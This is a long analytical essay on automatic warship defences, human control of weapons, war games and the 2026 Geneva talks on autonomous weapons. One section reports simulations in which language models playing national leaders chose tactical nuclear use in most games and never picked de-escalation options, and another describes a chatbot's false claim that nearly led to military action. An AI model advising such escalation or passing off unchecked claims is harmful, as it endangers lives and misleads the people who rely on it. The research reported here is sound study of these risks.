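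In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) uses the incident to question the comfort people take from having a human in the loop. He contrasts it with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false and did not pass it on. Petrov knew that the warning came from a computer. The officials who received the report on the Chinese ship apparently did not know that its central claim came from one, so they had less reason to doubt it.

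The incident also offers some support for human oversight, because people stopped the operation, but the support would be stronger if their check had been routine. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. Intelligence officials also said that the rapid adoption of AI put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. A permanent label on any finding that came from a chatbot would be a simple improvement, because the next reader would know to check the original evidence.

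### Two war games with human players

Researchers use war games to study crises that have never happened. In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. It describes a game set in a future East Asia in which China tries to extend its control over the region, and the United States and its allies resist. Both sides have many autonomous systems. The players decided how much freedom to give their machines, and changed the settings during the conflict to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

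Switching a ship's weapons to automatic is a risky way to signal determination, because an opponent cannot see the change. The danger of a mistaken launch begins at once, but the opponent learns of the switch only if the navy announces it and is believed. The game's results also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attack on them is more likely to start a war.

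RAND's researchers called their work exploratory. A single game can reveal how a crisis might escalate, but not how likely that is. The result also depended on how the designers imagined weapons that did not yet exist.

A more recent game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution dealt more directly with warships. Keating took part in autumn 2025, in a group that advised China's president during a crisis over Taiwan. The group could turn on an AI hub that coordinated the defences of all Chinese ships in the area. The hub could tell friend from foe and fire in response to threats, but it had never been in combat and had reached only 95% accuracy in tests. How many of its warnings would be real also depends on the share of tracks that are hostile.

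Keating's group turned the system on but required a human order before each shot. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing several people. This was a fault under the definitions used for the naval cases, because the system fired without the required order. The rule did not prevent the launch, just as keeping the launch key in the captain's safe did not prevent the one on Peder Skram.

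The malfunction and the angry American reaction were part of the game's script, so the game is not evidence that either is likely. The players' choices are more informative. According to Keating, all the groups kept the system in its human-in-the-loop setting throughout the crisis, however dangerous it became. This suggests that people who have time to discuss the question are reluctant to give up control. But Keating's fellow players were congressional staff and China specialists in a conference room, and a crew with a missile half a minute away might choose differently.

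### Simulated crises played by language models

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An early study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early in the simulations, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date.

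In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose an action.

According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games (20 of 21). In 76% (16 of 21), at least one model threatened a strategic nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, because it limited its strikes to military targets or avoided population centres.

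Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models never used any of their eight de-escalation options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. It also reports that models de-escalated 25% of the time after a nuclear attack, although other accounts give 18%. The models could have de-escalated without using any of the eight options if de-escalating meant choosing a milder attack next time rather than making a concession.

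Twenty-one games are a small sample. If the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to almost 100%. They were not fully independent, because the same three models played all of them. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme, often with a country facing a first strike or annihilation, and that Payne did not use the companies' top models.

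League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. Dustin League and William Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. They tried three versions of the game:

| Version of the game | Result |
|---|---|
| Both countries set their own aims | They avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations |
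| Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons | They avoided war, with no demonstrations |
| Red had an explicit aim, to settle the dispute on its own terms | They used nuclear weapons |

League and Dawson suggest that the aims in a game, rather than a built-in tendency of the models, may cause escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, had instead blamed training texts for containing much more about deterrence and coercion than about compromise. Both explanations could be right, since a model may learn aggressive strategies from its training texts and use them only when its task seems to call for them.

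League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot settle the matter. Their players could also write any move, whereas Payne's chose from a list. Choosing from a list does not always lead to extreme choices, however. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared a human player with several models in a simulated US-China crisis over Taiwan. The options went up to military operations against China. For one decision in the opening round, the recorded choices were to sail through the Taiwan Strait or to hold exercises with allies, which the instructors had rated low to medium in severity.

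League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the aims and the type of move. This would help separate the explanations. It would not show whether other models behave the same way, because running one model a thousand times measures its bias more precisely but does not remove it.

### What these games can show about ships

None of these games tested whether a model can correctly identify a radar track. The models played national leaders and received written descriptions of events. A shipboard aid receives speeds, heights and IFF replies, and its most important errors are false alarms and misses. How often a model chooses nuclear weapons in a game may not predict how well it classifies aircraft. The Royal Navy's missile trials are more relevant to ships than Payne's 21 games, even though the navy published fewer numbers.

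The games are more relevant to the advice that reaches senior commanders. Keating notes that the general commanding US forces in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT for help with command decisions. League and Dawson's third version is a warning because military staff will normally give a model an explicit objective. An officer who asks how to win a dispute may get more aggressive advice than one who asks what the options are. Navies could easily test this by giving a model the same naval incident with several differently worded objectives.

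Panda and Reddie make the more basic objection that games played by language models provide data about the models, but not about how people behave in a crisis. League and Dawson accept this but think the models are worth studying, since future decisions will probably come from people and AI working together. Few of the published games test such teams. The near miss with the Chinese ship suggests that researchers should test them, because the danger came from the way people used a chatbot's answer.

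### Would an enemy accept that a machine was to blame?

A country whose automatic defences kill foreign sailors might blame the machine and say that nobody had wanted a fight. It is hard to test whether this would calm the other side. In the cleanest experiment, researchers would give similar people the same account of a mistaken launch, vary only whether an officer, an automatic system or a faulty part caused it, and ask how their country should respond. The two experiments described here addressed related but different questions.

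Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) placed national security professionals in a crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. Those who lost a drone responded with more restraint than those who lost a crewed aircraft. The study supports the idea that machines can limit escalation, but only when a machine is what gets shot down. When a machine kills people, the deaths create pressure to retaliate regardless of who or what fired.

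Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In earlier survey experiments, they had asked British members of parliament and the public about a Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that a threat could be more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because leaders would have less opportunity to back down. A navy could make the same kind of threat by announcing that its ships would automatically fire on anyone who crossed a line. But the announcement would make the navy's excuse less believable if a ship later fired by accident.

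The real cases suggest that relations between the two countries matter more than the cause of an attack. Iraq said its pilot had attacked USS Stark by mistake, and the United States, which leaned towards Iraq in its war with Iran, accepted an apology and compensation. The United States also said it had shot down Flight 655 by mistake, but Iran took the United States to court. Both attacks involved human decisions, so they cannot show whether blaming a machine would have helped.

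Early explanations are also unreliable. Officials first blamed a mechanical failure for Yugiri's shootdown of an American aircraft, then blamed the ship's crew. Denmark changed its explanation for the Peder Skram launch within days. If a navy blamed software within hours of a launch, a foreign government would have good reason to distrust the claim. Recorded mode settings and firing commands could support it, but the navy may not want to show them to an enemy.

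### How two automatic defences could set each other off

Keating cites Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, which warns of a "flash war" in which automated weapons would react to one another, as automatic trading programs did in the stock market's flash crash of 2010. In that crash, the main American share index lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes and recovered most of it in less than an hour.

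Suppose two hostile warships are 40 km apart, both in automatic mode. The first ship's software mistakes a bird or radar clutter for an attack and launches an interceptor towards the second ship. The second ship's radar detects a fast object coming straight at it. The object meets the software's criteria for launching, so the second ship launches too, and the first ship now detects a real missile. After the first mistake, both systems react correctly to what their radars detect.

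Whether the exchange grows depends on how many shots each shot provokes. Let *m* be the average number of missiles that one side launches in response to each missile from the other. The expected total from one mistaken launch is

*1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)*

as long as *m* is below 1. If *m* is 0.5, one mistake leads to an average of two launches, including the mistake itself. If it is 0.9, the average is ten. If *m* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the exchange can continue until somebody stops it or the ships run out of missiles.

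If *m* is 2, the two ships would launch an average of 63 missiles by the fifth reply. If each system needs 5 seconds to detect a launch and respond, the five replies take 25 seconds. A missile flying at 900 metres per second needs 44 seconds to cover 40 km, so the ships would launch all five replies before the first missile arrived, and neither captain would have time to call the other.

The numbers are invented, and real defences have features that should keep *m* low. They are normally set to fire at incoming objects, not at the ship that launched them. An interceptor that will clearly miss should not trigger a reply. Phalanx has such a short range that two guns could threaten each other only if the ships were very close. No account reports that the battleship Missouri fired back when Jarrett's Phalanx hit it. Two purely defensive systems would therefore probably stop after a few shots.

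The danger is much greater if a navy also automates counterfire, meaning attacks on the ship or battery that fired, because a single false alarm can then lead to an attack on a crew who did nothing. Navies have a reason to consider automating it, since destroying the launcher prevents further missiles. But keeping counterfire semi-automatic would preserve most of the speed of automatic defence, because the ship could still shoot down incoming missiles while an officer decided whether to attack their source.

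There is little evidence on how often such exchanges would happen. *Algorithmic Stability*, published by CSIS, says that arguments about AI's destabilising effects have had little testing. The flash crash is only a rough guide, because trading programs deal with each other all day, while hostile ships' defences rarely fire. The crash also ended partly because an exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, whereas no outside body can pause a naval battle.

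Each navy could limit how many missiles the system on each of its own ships may launch before an officer has to renew its permission. With a limit of four on each ship, the exchange above could not exceed eight launches without a renewal. But a ship that fires two interceptors at each incoming missile would reach its limit after the second missile of a real raid, and an officer would have to renew the permission before the third arrived.

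## Rules on human control: the US directive and the Geneva talks

For now, each navy would decide for itself whether to limit how many missiles a ship may launch automatically, because no treaty in force deals specifically with weapons that select their own targets. The United States has a detailed internal policy, Directive 3000.09, but it exempts most automatic ship defences from its strictest review. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting international rules, but did not decide whether those rules will be binding.

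### What the US directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) updates a 2012 policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not all aircraft of a given model. By these definitions, a ship's weapon in automatic mode is autonomous, because the crew have chosen only a class of targets.

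Under the directive's main rule, engineers must design both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", so the Pentagon can accept a different level for a close-in gun than for a missile that searches for targets over land. The directive also sets no minimum time for a person to decide.

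Both kinds must pass realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. After the first operational tests, the Pentagon's testing office can require further tests when the software changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work. The controls must give trained operators clear information about the state of the system, including which actions they must take and which the system will take by itself.

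These duties also apply in semi-automatic mode. They are directly relevant to USS Gettysburg, which sailed with its IFF defect more than a year and a half after the directive's 2023 version took effect. Either the tests missed the defect or the Navy accepted it, and the public record does not show which.

Crews are meant to update doctrine statements when the ship changes region. The directive provides for tests of each "new or revised operating state", but it is unclear whether a new set of doctrine statements counts as one. If it does not, a crew could change what an automatic system will fire at without a new test.

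The directive allows for some unintended engagements. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing these to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never firing. A crew makes the same trade between false alarms and misses when it sets thresholds, but the directive doesn't give a number for what is acceptable. Patriot's record in 2003 could be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on whether officials counted one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights or two wrong engagements out of 11.

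### Senior review and the exemption for ships

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research at the first and the head of acquisition at the second. At the second review, the officials check that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

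Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases do not need this review if they meet certain conditions. The table applies these conditions to two actions a ship might take automatically.

| Condition for the exemption | Shooting down incoming missiles | Firing back at the ship that launched them |
|---|---|---|
| An operator supervises and can stop the weapon | Yes, if someone is at the console | Yes, if someone is at the console |
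| The targets are materiel, meaning equipment | Yes | Unclear, because the enemy ship has a crew |
| The weapon intercepts a sudden or massed attack, in local defence | Yes | No, because hitting the launcher does not intercept the missile |
| The ship or base has people on it | Yes | Yes |

Automatic defence against missiles is therefore exempt from the senior review, while automatic counterfire would need it. This distinction is sensible because counterfire could turn one false alarm into an exchange of missiles.

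It is harder to tell whether the exemption covers firing at aircraft, because a fighter or an airliner is equipment with people inside, and the directive does not discuss this. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes Phalanx as a defence against missiles, aircraft or other close threats and treats it as exempt. Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, so his reading suggests that officials count a crewed aircraft as materiel. If so, the exemption that covers a gun firing at missiles could also cover a ship firing long-range missiles at aircraft in automatic mode, although a mistake could kill hundreds of people instead of two.

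The exemption removes only the extra review. The duties to test the weapon, check its legality and train its operators remain, and commanders may not use it outside the exempt purposes without approval. A separate exemption covers supervised defence of uncrewed vessels on operations, where the supervisor would be elsewhere and could not physically shut down a faulty machine.

### No requirement for a human in the loop

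The US directive requires human judgement, which Horowitz takes to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. That decision can come well before the weapon finds its target. American officials often say that US policy requires a human in the loop, but Horowitz calls this a myth. The directive's drafters left that phrase out on purpose.

Phalanx is his main example. A commander authorises the gun's use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic when there are too many threats for a person to handle. People have then exercised judgement twice, even though nobody approves each burst. He thinks terms like "human in the loop" are misleading because they imply continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have after launch. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, for which the US promised in a 2022 policy to keep a human in the loop.

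He reads the text correctly, but his example is weaker than he suggests. He writes that crews have used Phalanx safely for decades, but he omits two deaths in drone exercises and the rounds that USS Jarrett fired into USS Missouri. If Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode, its crew had exercised both of the judgements he describes, but those judgements were about a class of targets and could not stop the gun from treating chaff as part of that class.

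The directive also doesn't require the human check that the US Navy normally keeps in Aegis, so the Navy could drop that check without breaking Pentagon policy. Horowitz noted in May 2025 that the directive still governed US policy but that the Trump administration was free to revise or replace it.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in a paper on British policy. A government spokesperson had promised that year that weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to ask how much control that was. Bode and Watts add that Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction". No fielded ship defence comes close to such understanding, so none was autonomous by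 the British definition.

The phrase became central to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. According to Horowitz, the United States consistently opposed the phrase because it implied more supervision than many existing weapons receive.

A group of government experts (GGE) worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The table tracks the wording on human control from 2013 to 2026. Its sources are Bode and Watts for 2013, Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* for 2024, the group's *Rolling text* (2025) for 2025, and statements at UN meetings for 2026.

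| Date | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Meaningful human control | A campaign group's proposal |
| November 2024 | Context-appropriate human control and judgement | The draft bans the use of weapons that lack it |
| December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | "Needed" to comply with the law; states "should" ensure it |
| September 2026 | Control and human judgment | A requirement for complying with the law of armed conflict, in a non-binding text |

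The most important change came between the 2024 and 2025 drafts. The 2024 draft would have banned weapons that lack human control, which made control a separate requirement. In the 2025 draft, control is a means of obeying existing rules, so a government could argue that a weapon that obeys them without much control is acceptable. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair also moved human control from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. That makes it easier to argue that the law does not yet require human control.

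The word order also changed. In "human judgement and control", the word "human" describes both nouns, but when delegates discussed the final text, the chair and Türkiye's representative referred to "control and human judgment", where it expressly describes only judgement. The change may be only stylistic, but diplomats do not usually reorder a disputed phrase by accident. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

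### Did air defences lower the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that the retreat began long before the talks, in the way militaries used air defences. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied five shootdowns in detail: Flight 655, the two Patriot cases, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. In the last two, people on land apparently misidentified the airliners and decided to fire at them.

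They conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in two ways. Operators often cannot exercise it as fast as the machines act, and it has come to mean less as militaries handed more and more tasks to machines and got used to what remained. Without anyone announcing a new standard, governments came in practice to regard a person watching a screen as enough.

The catalogue is better evidence of what these systems can do than of how crews use them, because it relies on public sources and militaries rarely publish their mode settings. The five shootdowns were selected because they were failures, so they can show how supervision fails but not how often it works.

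Military practice is also mixed. The US Army's Weapon Safe setting gave Patriot crews back some control after 2003, and the US Navy still interrupts Aegis before it fires.

The diplomatic record supports Bode and Watts more strongly. According to Horowitz, Washington rejects "meaningful human control" because existing weapons would not meet it. Bode and Watts warned of this effect, in which weapons already in service determine what a new rule may require.

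### An operator with ten seconds to veto

Bode and Watts want international law to set three conditions for human control, in addition to the ability to stop an attack. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. The operator must also understand the situation around the ship and be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it.

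Suppose a ship is in automatic mode and the display warns that the system will fire at an unidentified track in ten seconds. The operator needs perhaps two seconds to notice the warning and find the track, three to read its speed, height and IFF status, and one to press the button that holds fire, which leaves four seconds to decide whether to hold fire.

Operators have to learn how the system behaves beforehand, from training and honest fault reports. An operator who knows that IFF has been losing half its replies will treat a missing reply as weaker evidence that a contact is hostile, but nobody can learn that in four seconds. The operator must also already know whether friendly jets are due back, because radioing the carrier and waiting for an answer would use up all the remaining time.

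Questioning the machine's output is the hardest condition to meet, because the operator needs evidence that does not depend on the same software. Two readings of Flight 655's height taken four seconds apart would have differed by only about 120 feet, which a tired operator might easily miss.

Most of the control in this example therefore has to exist before the warning appears. Horowitz disagrees with Bode and Watts mainly about when to measure control. A well-briefed crew with an hour to think can meet all three conditions when deciding whether to switch on automatic mode, but almost no crew can meet them for each shot against a fast missile. Bode and Watts insist on control over specific targeting decisions, which suggests that they mean the individual shot. A treaty that adopted their conditions without specifying which decision they apply to would encourage every navy to choose the easier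 reading.

### What a veto is worth

The value of a hurried veto also depends on how well the operator can tell right shots from wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of the system's intended shots that are aimed at real attacks, *c* the chance that the operator stops a wrong shot, and *w* the chance that the operator stops a right one. With *F* and *M* as before for the costs of a wrong shot and a missed attack, the veto saves more lives than it costs when

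*c × (1 − p) × F > w × p × M*

In the earlier example of a raid, 96% of the warnings were real. If a wrong shot kills 290 people and a missed attack kills 37, the operator must be at least about three times as likely to stop a wrong shot as a right one to avoid doing more harm than good. An operator who cannot tell wrong shots from right ones stops both at the same rate, and so causes more deaths than they prevent.

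The requirement is far stricter for a close-in gun, where a wrong shot might kill two people. Even if an operator stopped every wrong shot in the raid, the vetoes would lose more lives than they saved if the operator also stopped more than about one right shot in 440. On the quiet day, when 91% of warnings were false, nearly any veto of a long-range missile would save lives on average, and leaving automatic mode off would save more.

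A rule that demands the same human control over every weapon at all times would therefore be poor. A person's approval is most useful for long-range missiles in quiet conditions, when there is usually also more time to give it, and least useful for last-resort guns during a raid.

### The case for automatic defence

Supporters of automatic ship defences argue that some attacks, such as a raid by low, fast missiles, leave no alternative to automatic fire. This is a strong reason to have an automatic mode but a weaker reason to leave it on, because a trained operator has time to approve a shot at a single slower missile.

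They also point out that the targets are mostly objects. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accepts part of this. In an interview with the news agency AFP, carried in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), he said warship missile defences are autonomous weapons that have existed for decades. He considered their risks relatively limited because they operate on the high seas against missiles with recognisable signatures. He was more worried about weapons that search for targets on land.

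Gisel's reasoning depends on both those circumstances, and neither was present when the Vincennes fired at an airliner near an airport. The argument about objects is much sounder for a short-range gun than for a missile that can reach airliners.

Another argument is that human approval can be a formality, as it was on Chin Chiang. Joshua Keating made a similar criticism in October 2026, prompted by the false report on the Chinese ship. Navies that want more automation conclude from this that approval adds little, while Bode and Watts demand better approval. The cases support Bode and Watts where a quick check was available, as on Vincennes and Gettysburg.

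Human approval would be more meaningful if people were guaranteed time to decide. A proposal from April 2026 would set a minimum decision time, with an exemption for urgent defence. Without the exemption, a 30-second minimum would leave a ship unable to defend itself against a missile that arrives 27 seconds after crossing the radar horizon. But the exemption also means the rule would not apply to ship defences when operators have the least time. The rule could still slow down automatic counterfire, or a boarding based on a single intelligence report.

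A minimum time would also not have saved Flight 655. Captain Rogers had 3 minutes 40 seconds, far longer than any minimum a navy would accept for air defence, and he spent it listening to false reports. Requiring one specified check, such as reading the altitude twice or calling the carrier, would have helped more in both American naval cases than a longer wait.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

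The experts finished their text on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), although the session ran into the early hours of the next day. A United Nations transcript shows that the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom of officially treating a meeting that runs past its deadline as if it had ended on time.

Changes made in the last hours of the talks weakened the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on these changes, which removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of explainability and traceability matters most for learned models, because investigators cannot read them after an accident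 as they can read a doctrine statement. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility in the passages on human judgement.

The treaty's members then met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing law was enough. The members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

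Russia delayed the opening of the Geneva talks by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). Delegates announced a compromise at about 4:30 on the Saturday morning. States will prepare a text in 2027 and 2028 and decide on its legal form afterwards.

Accounts differ on how much this achieved. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) presents it as an extension of the talks, while Al Bayan, drawing on the Swiss foreign ministry, describes it as the start of drafting. The new mandate calls for a text, which goes beyond further discussion. But the experts had already produced a text, and their disagreement over whether it should be binding remains unresolved.

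The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the views that several other governments had given at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its own methods. Britain and China welcomed the experts' text and wanted work to continue by consensus, but neither committed itself to binding rules. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and said that another mandate merely to talk would solve nothing.

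Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention if the consensus rule keeps blocking a treaty. Supporters could then agree on stricter rules, but those rules would not bind a state that stayed out. The United States, which operates Aegis and Phalanx, would probably stay out.

### Would the rules cover ship defences?

The agreed description of an autonomous weapon very probably includes warship weapons that fire automatically. In the December 2025 draft, an autonomous weapon is a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Phalanx does this in automatic mode. Under the draft, a weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets, so a navy could not exclude its weapons by citing its doctrine statements.

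The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains why that clause was necessary. People always do part of the identification in advance, by choosing the criteria for a class of targets, building the profile the system will match, and setting how close a match must be. Without the clause, a government could have said that a weapon was not autonomous because people had already identified the target.

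Before the experts adopted the final version, the chair ruled out two more grounds for arguing that a system falls outside the description. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the description depends on a system's capabilities, not its purpose or main function, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose. Horowitz's reason for exempting Phalanx in the United States, that it is purely defensive, would therefore not exempt it from the Geneva description. A ship that can fire automatically would fall under it even while its crew keep it in semi-automatic mode. The chair also explained that a class of targets from which the system picks what to attack is not a specific group chosen by people. The US directive draws the same distinction.

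A weapon can count as autonomous without being banned. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibits weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A short-range gun firing at missiles would normally meet that standard. Under the draft, states should also limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself, and make sure that people can switch it off in time. A cap on automatic launches before an officer renews permission would be one way to limit engagements. Another clause is meant to stop a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during use. Fixed doctrine statements comply with this easily, but a model that kept learning at sea might not.

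ICRC (2026) proposes adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and restricting the others to targets that are military objects by nature. An anti-ship missile is plainly such an object. A system set to fire at any fast, unidentified aircraft would be harder to justify, because a civilian aircraft could also meet those criteria.

Governments could still exclude ship defences from any rules. The December draft allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Türkiye stated for the record that it reads the final text as allowing autonomous functions for self-protection within limits that a person has authorised. Because many navies depend on such defences and even the ICRC considers their risks limited, any rules will most likely cover them but permit them under conditions.

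Such rules would still miss many of the accidents at sea. Human Rights Watch notes that the September text covers only international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The Phalanx deaths of 1983 and 1989, Yugiri's shooting down of an American aircraft and the killing of a fishing captain by Chin Chiang's missile all happened during peacetime exercises or drills. A rule about who selects the target also could not have prevented Peder Skram's Harpoon launch, because no person or system had selected a target before the missile left the ship.

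## Who is responsible: a worked example of a mistaken automatic launch

No court appears to have ruled on a killing by a warship in automatic mode. The Vincennes case came closest, but a person decided to fire, and the two governments settled before the court ruled. The example below is therefore invented.

Countries A and B are on bad terms but not at war. One night A's intelligence service warns one of its frigates, which is 40 km off B's coast, that B may attack it with anti-ship missiles within the hour. The captain switches the air defence system to automatic mode. Twenty minutes later one of B's coastguard aircraft, searching for a missing fishing boat, drops to 80 metres and flies towards the frigate at 120 metres per second. The aircraft does not answer the ship's IFF challenge because it carries no military codes.

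B has not planned an attack, but a learned classifier on the frigate gives the track a score of 94% for "missile". A person wrote the firing rule, which is to engage any inbound track within 15 km that scores above 90%. The rule has no minimum speed because its author also wanted to catch slow attack drones. A ten-second countdown appears on the operator's screen. The operator sees a high score, a direct approach and no IFF reply, and does not press the button that holds fire. The frigate's missile destroys the aircraft and kills all nine people aboard.

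This was a machine decision caused by a false alarm. It was also a precautionary launch, since nobody had confirmed an attack.

### Self-defence and imminent attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. According to the book chapter *Self-Defence as a Justification for War*, middle-sized states insisted on keeping this right when governments negotiated the Charter in 1945. The legal commentary *Action with Respect to Threats to the Peace* explains that self-defence had mattered much less before the twentieth century, when states needed no excuse to go to war.

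Lawyers disagree about the word "occurs". Read strictly, it means a state must wait until an attack has begun. A wider reading also allows anticipatory self-defence, which is the use of force against an attack that is about to happen. Supporters of the wider reading often cite the Caroline, a steamboat that British forces destroyed on the American side of the Niagara River in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that such force was justified only if the need was instant and overwhelming and left no time to deliberate.

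Most authors now accept some form of anticipatory self-defence but place a heavy burden of proof on the state, according to RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021). A test quoted in the law journal *JUSTICE* requires a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent.

This dispute makes little difference to the frigate's case. Switching on automatic mode is a precaution rather than a use of force, and the system then fires only at tracks it classes as missiles already in flight. If the track had been a missile, B's attack would have begun, and shooting it down would have been lawful on either reading. The wider reading would matter if the captain had used the warning to justify sinking a missile boat in B's harbour. A's legal difficulty is that the track was a coastguard aircraft and there was no attack, so A has to argue that its mistake excuses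 the launch.

### Whether an honest mistake excuses the state

On the objective view, a state has a right of self-defence only if it really is under attack, or about to be. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, an entry in an online handbook on the law of cyber operations, cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic for this view. Supporters of the view also rely on the International Court of Justice's 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s. The court held that the requirement of necessity was "strict and objective" and left a state no discretion. On this view, A would have used force unlawfully even if its crew made an honest mistake.

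The objective view is the better rule for mistaken launches because it makes the state that chose the weapon, and could have reduced the error, bear the loss. Under it, A owes B reparation, but this does not make anyone on the frigate a criminal. The opposing view is that a state breaks no rule if it honestly and reasonably believes it is under attack. Its supporters can point out that the objective view treats a careful navy and a careless one alike.

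The law of armed conflict, whose principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, may also apply, but it is disputed whether that law governs a first shot between two states at peace. Opinio Juris' *A Hypothetical About the Beginning of IAC* (2020) sets out the traditional position, that the law applies immediately to any use of force between states. It argues instead that human rights law should govern the first shot, because otherwise a state could almost never violate a foreign soldier's right to life. The killing itself would start an armed conflict, in which soldiers are lawful targets.

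If the law of armed conflict does apply, A has a better chance of being excused. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the principle of distinction. The evidence for this view is modest. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but it did not find that Eritrea had intended to hit civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the English High Court described the principle as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians. Other scholars think a violation does not require intent, because the treaties mention intent only when they define the related crimes.

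Pacholska tests the argument on an invented case in which a gun system guarding a base mistakes fleeing villagers with machetes for attackers. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to confirm the threat, they wrongly confirm it, and he authorises fire. He has broken no rule if he could not feasibly have done more. In the other version, the gun fires by itself, and the state has broken the law because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target.

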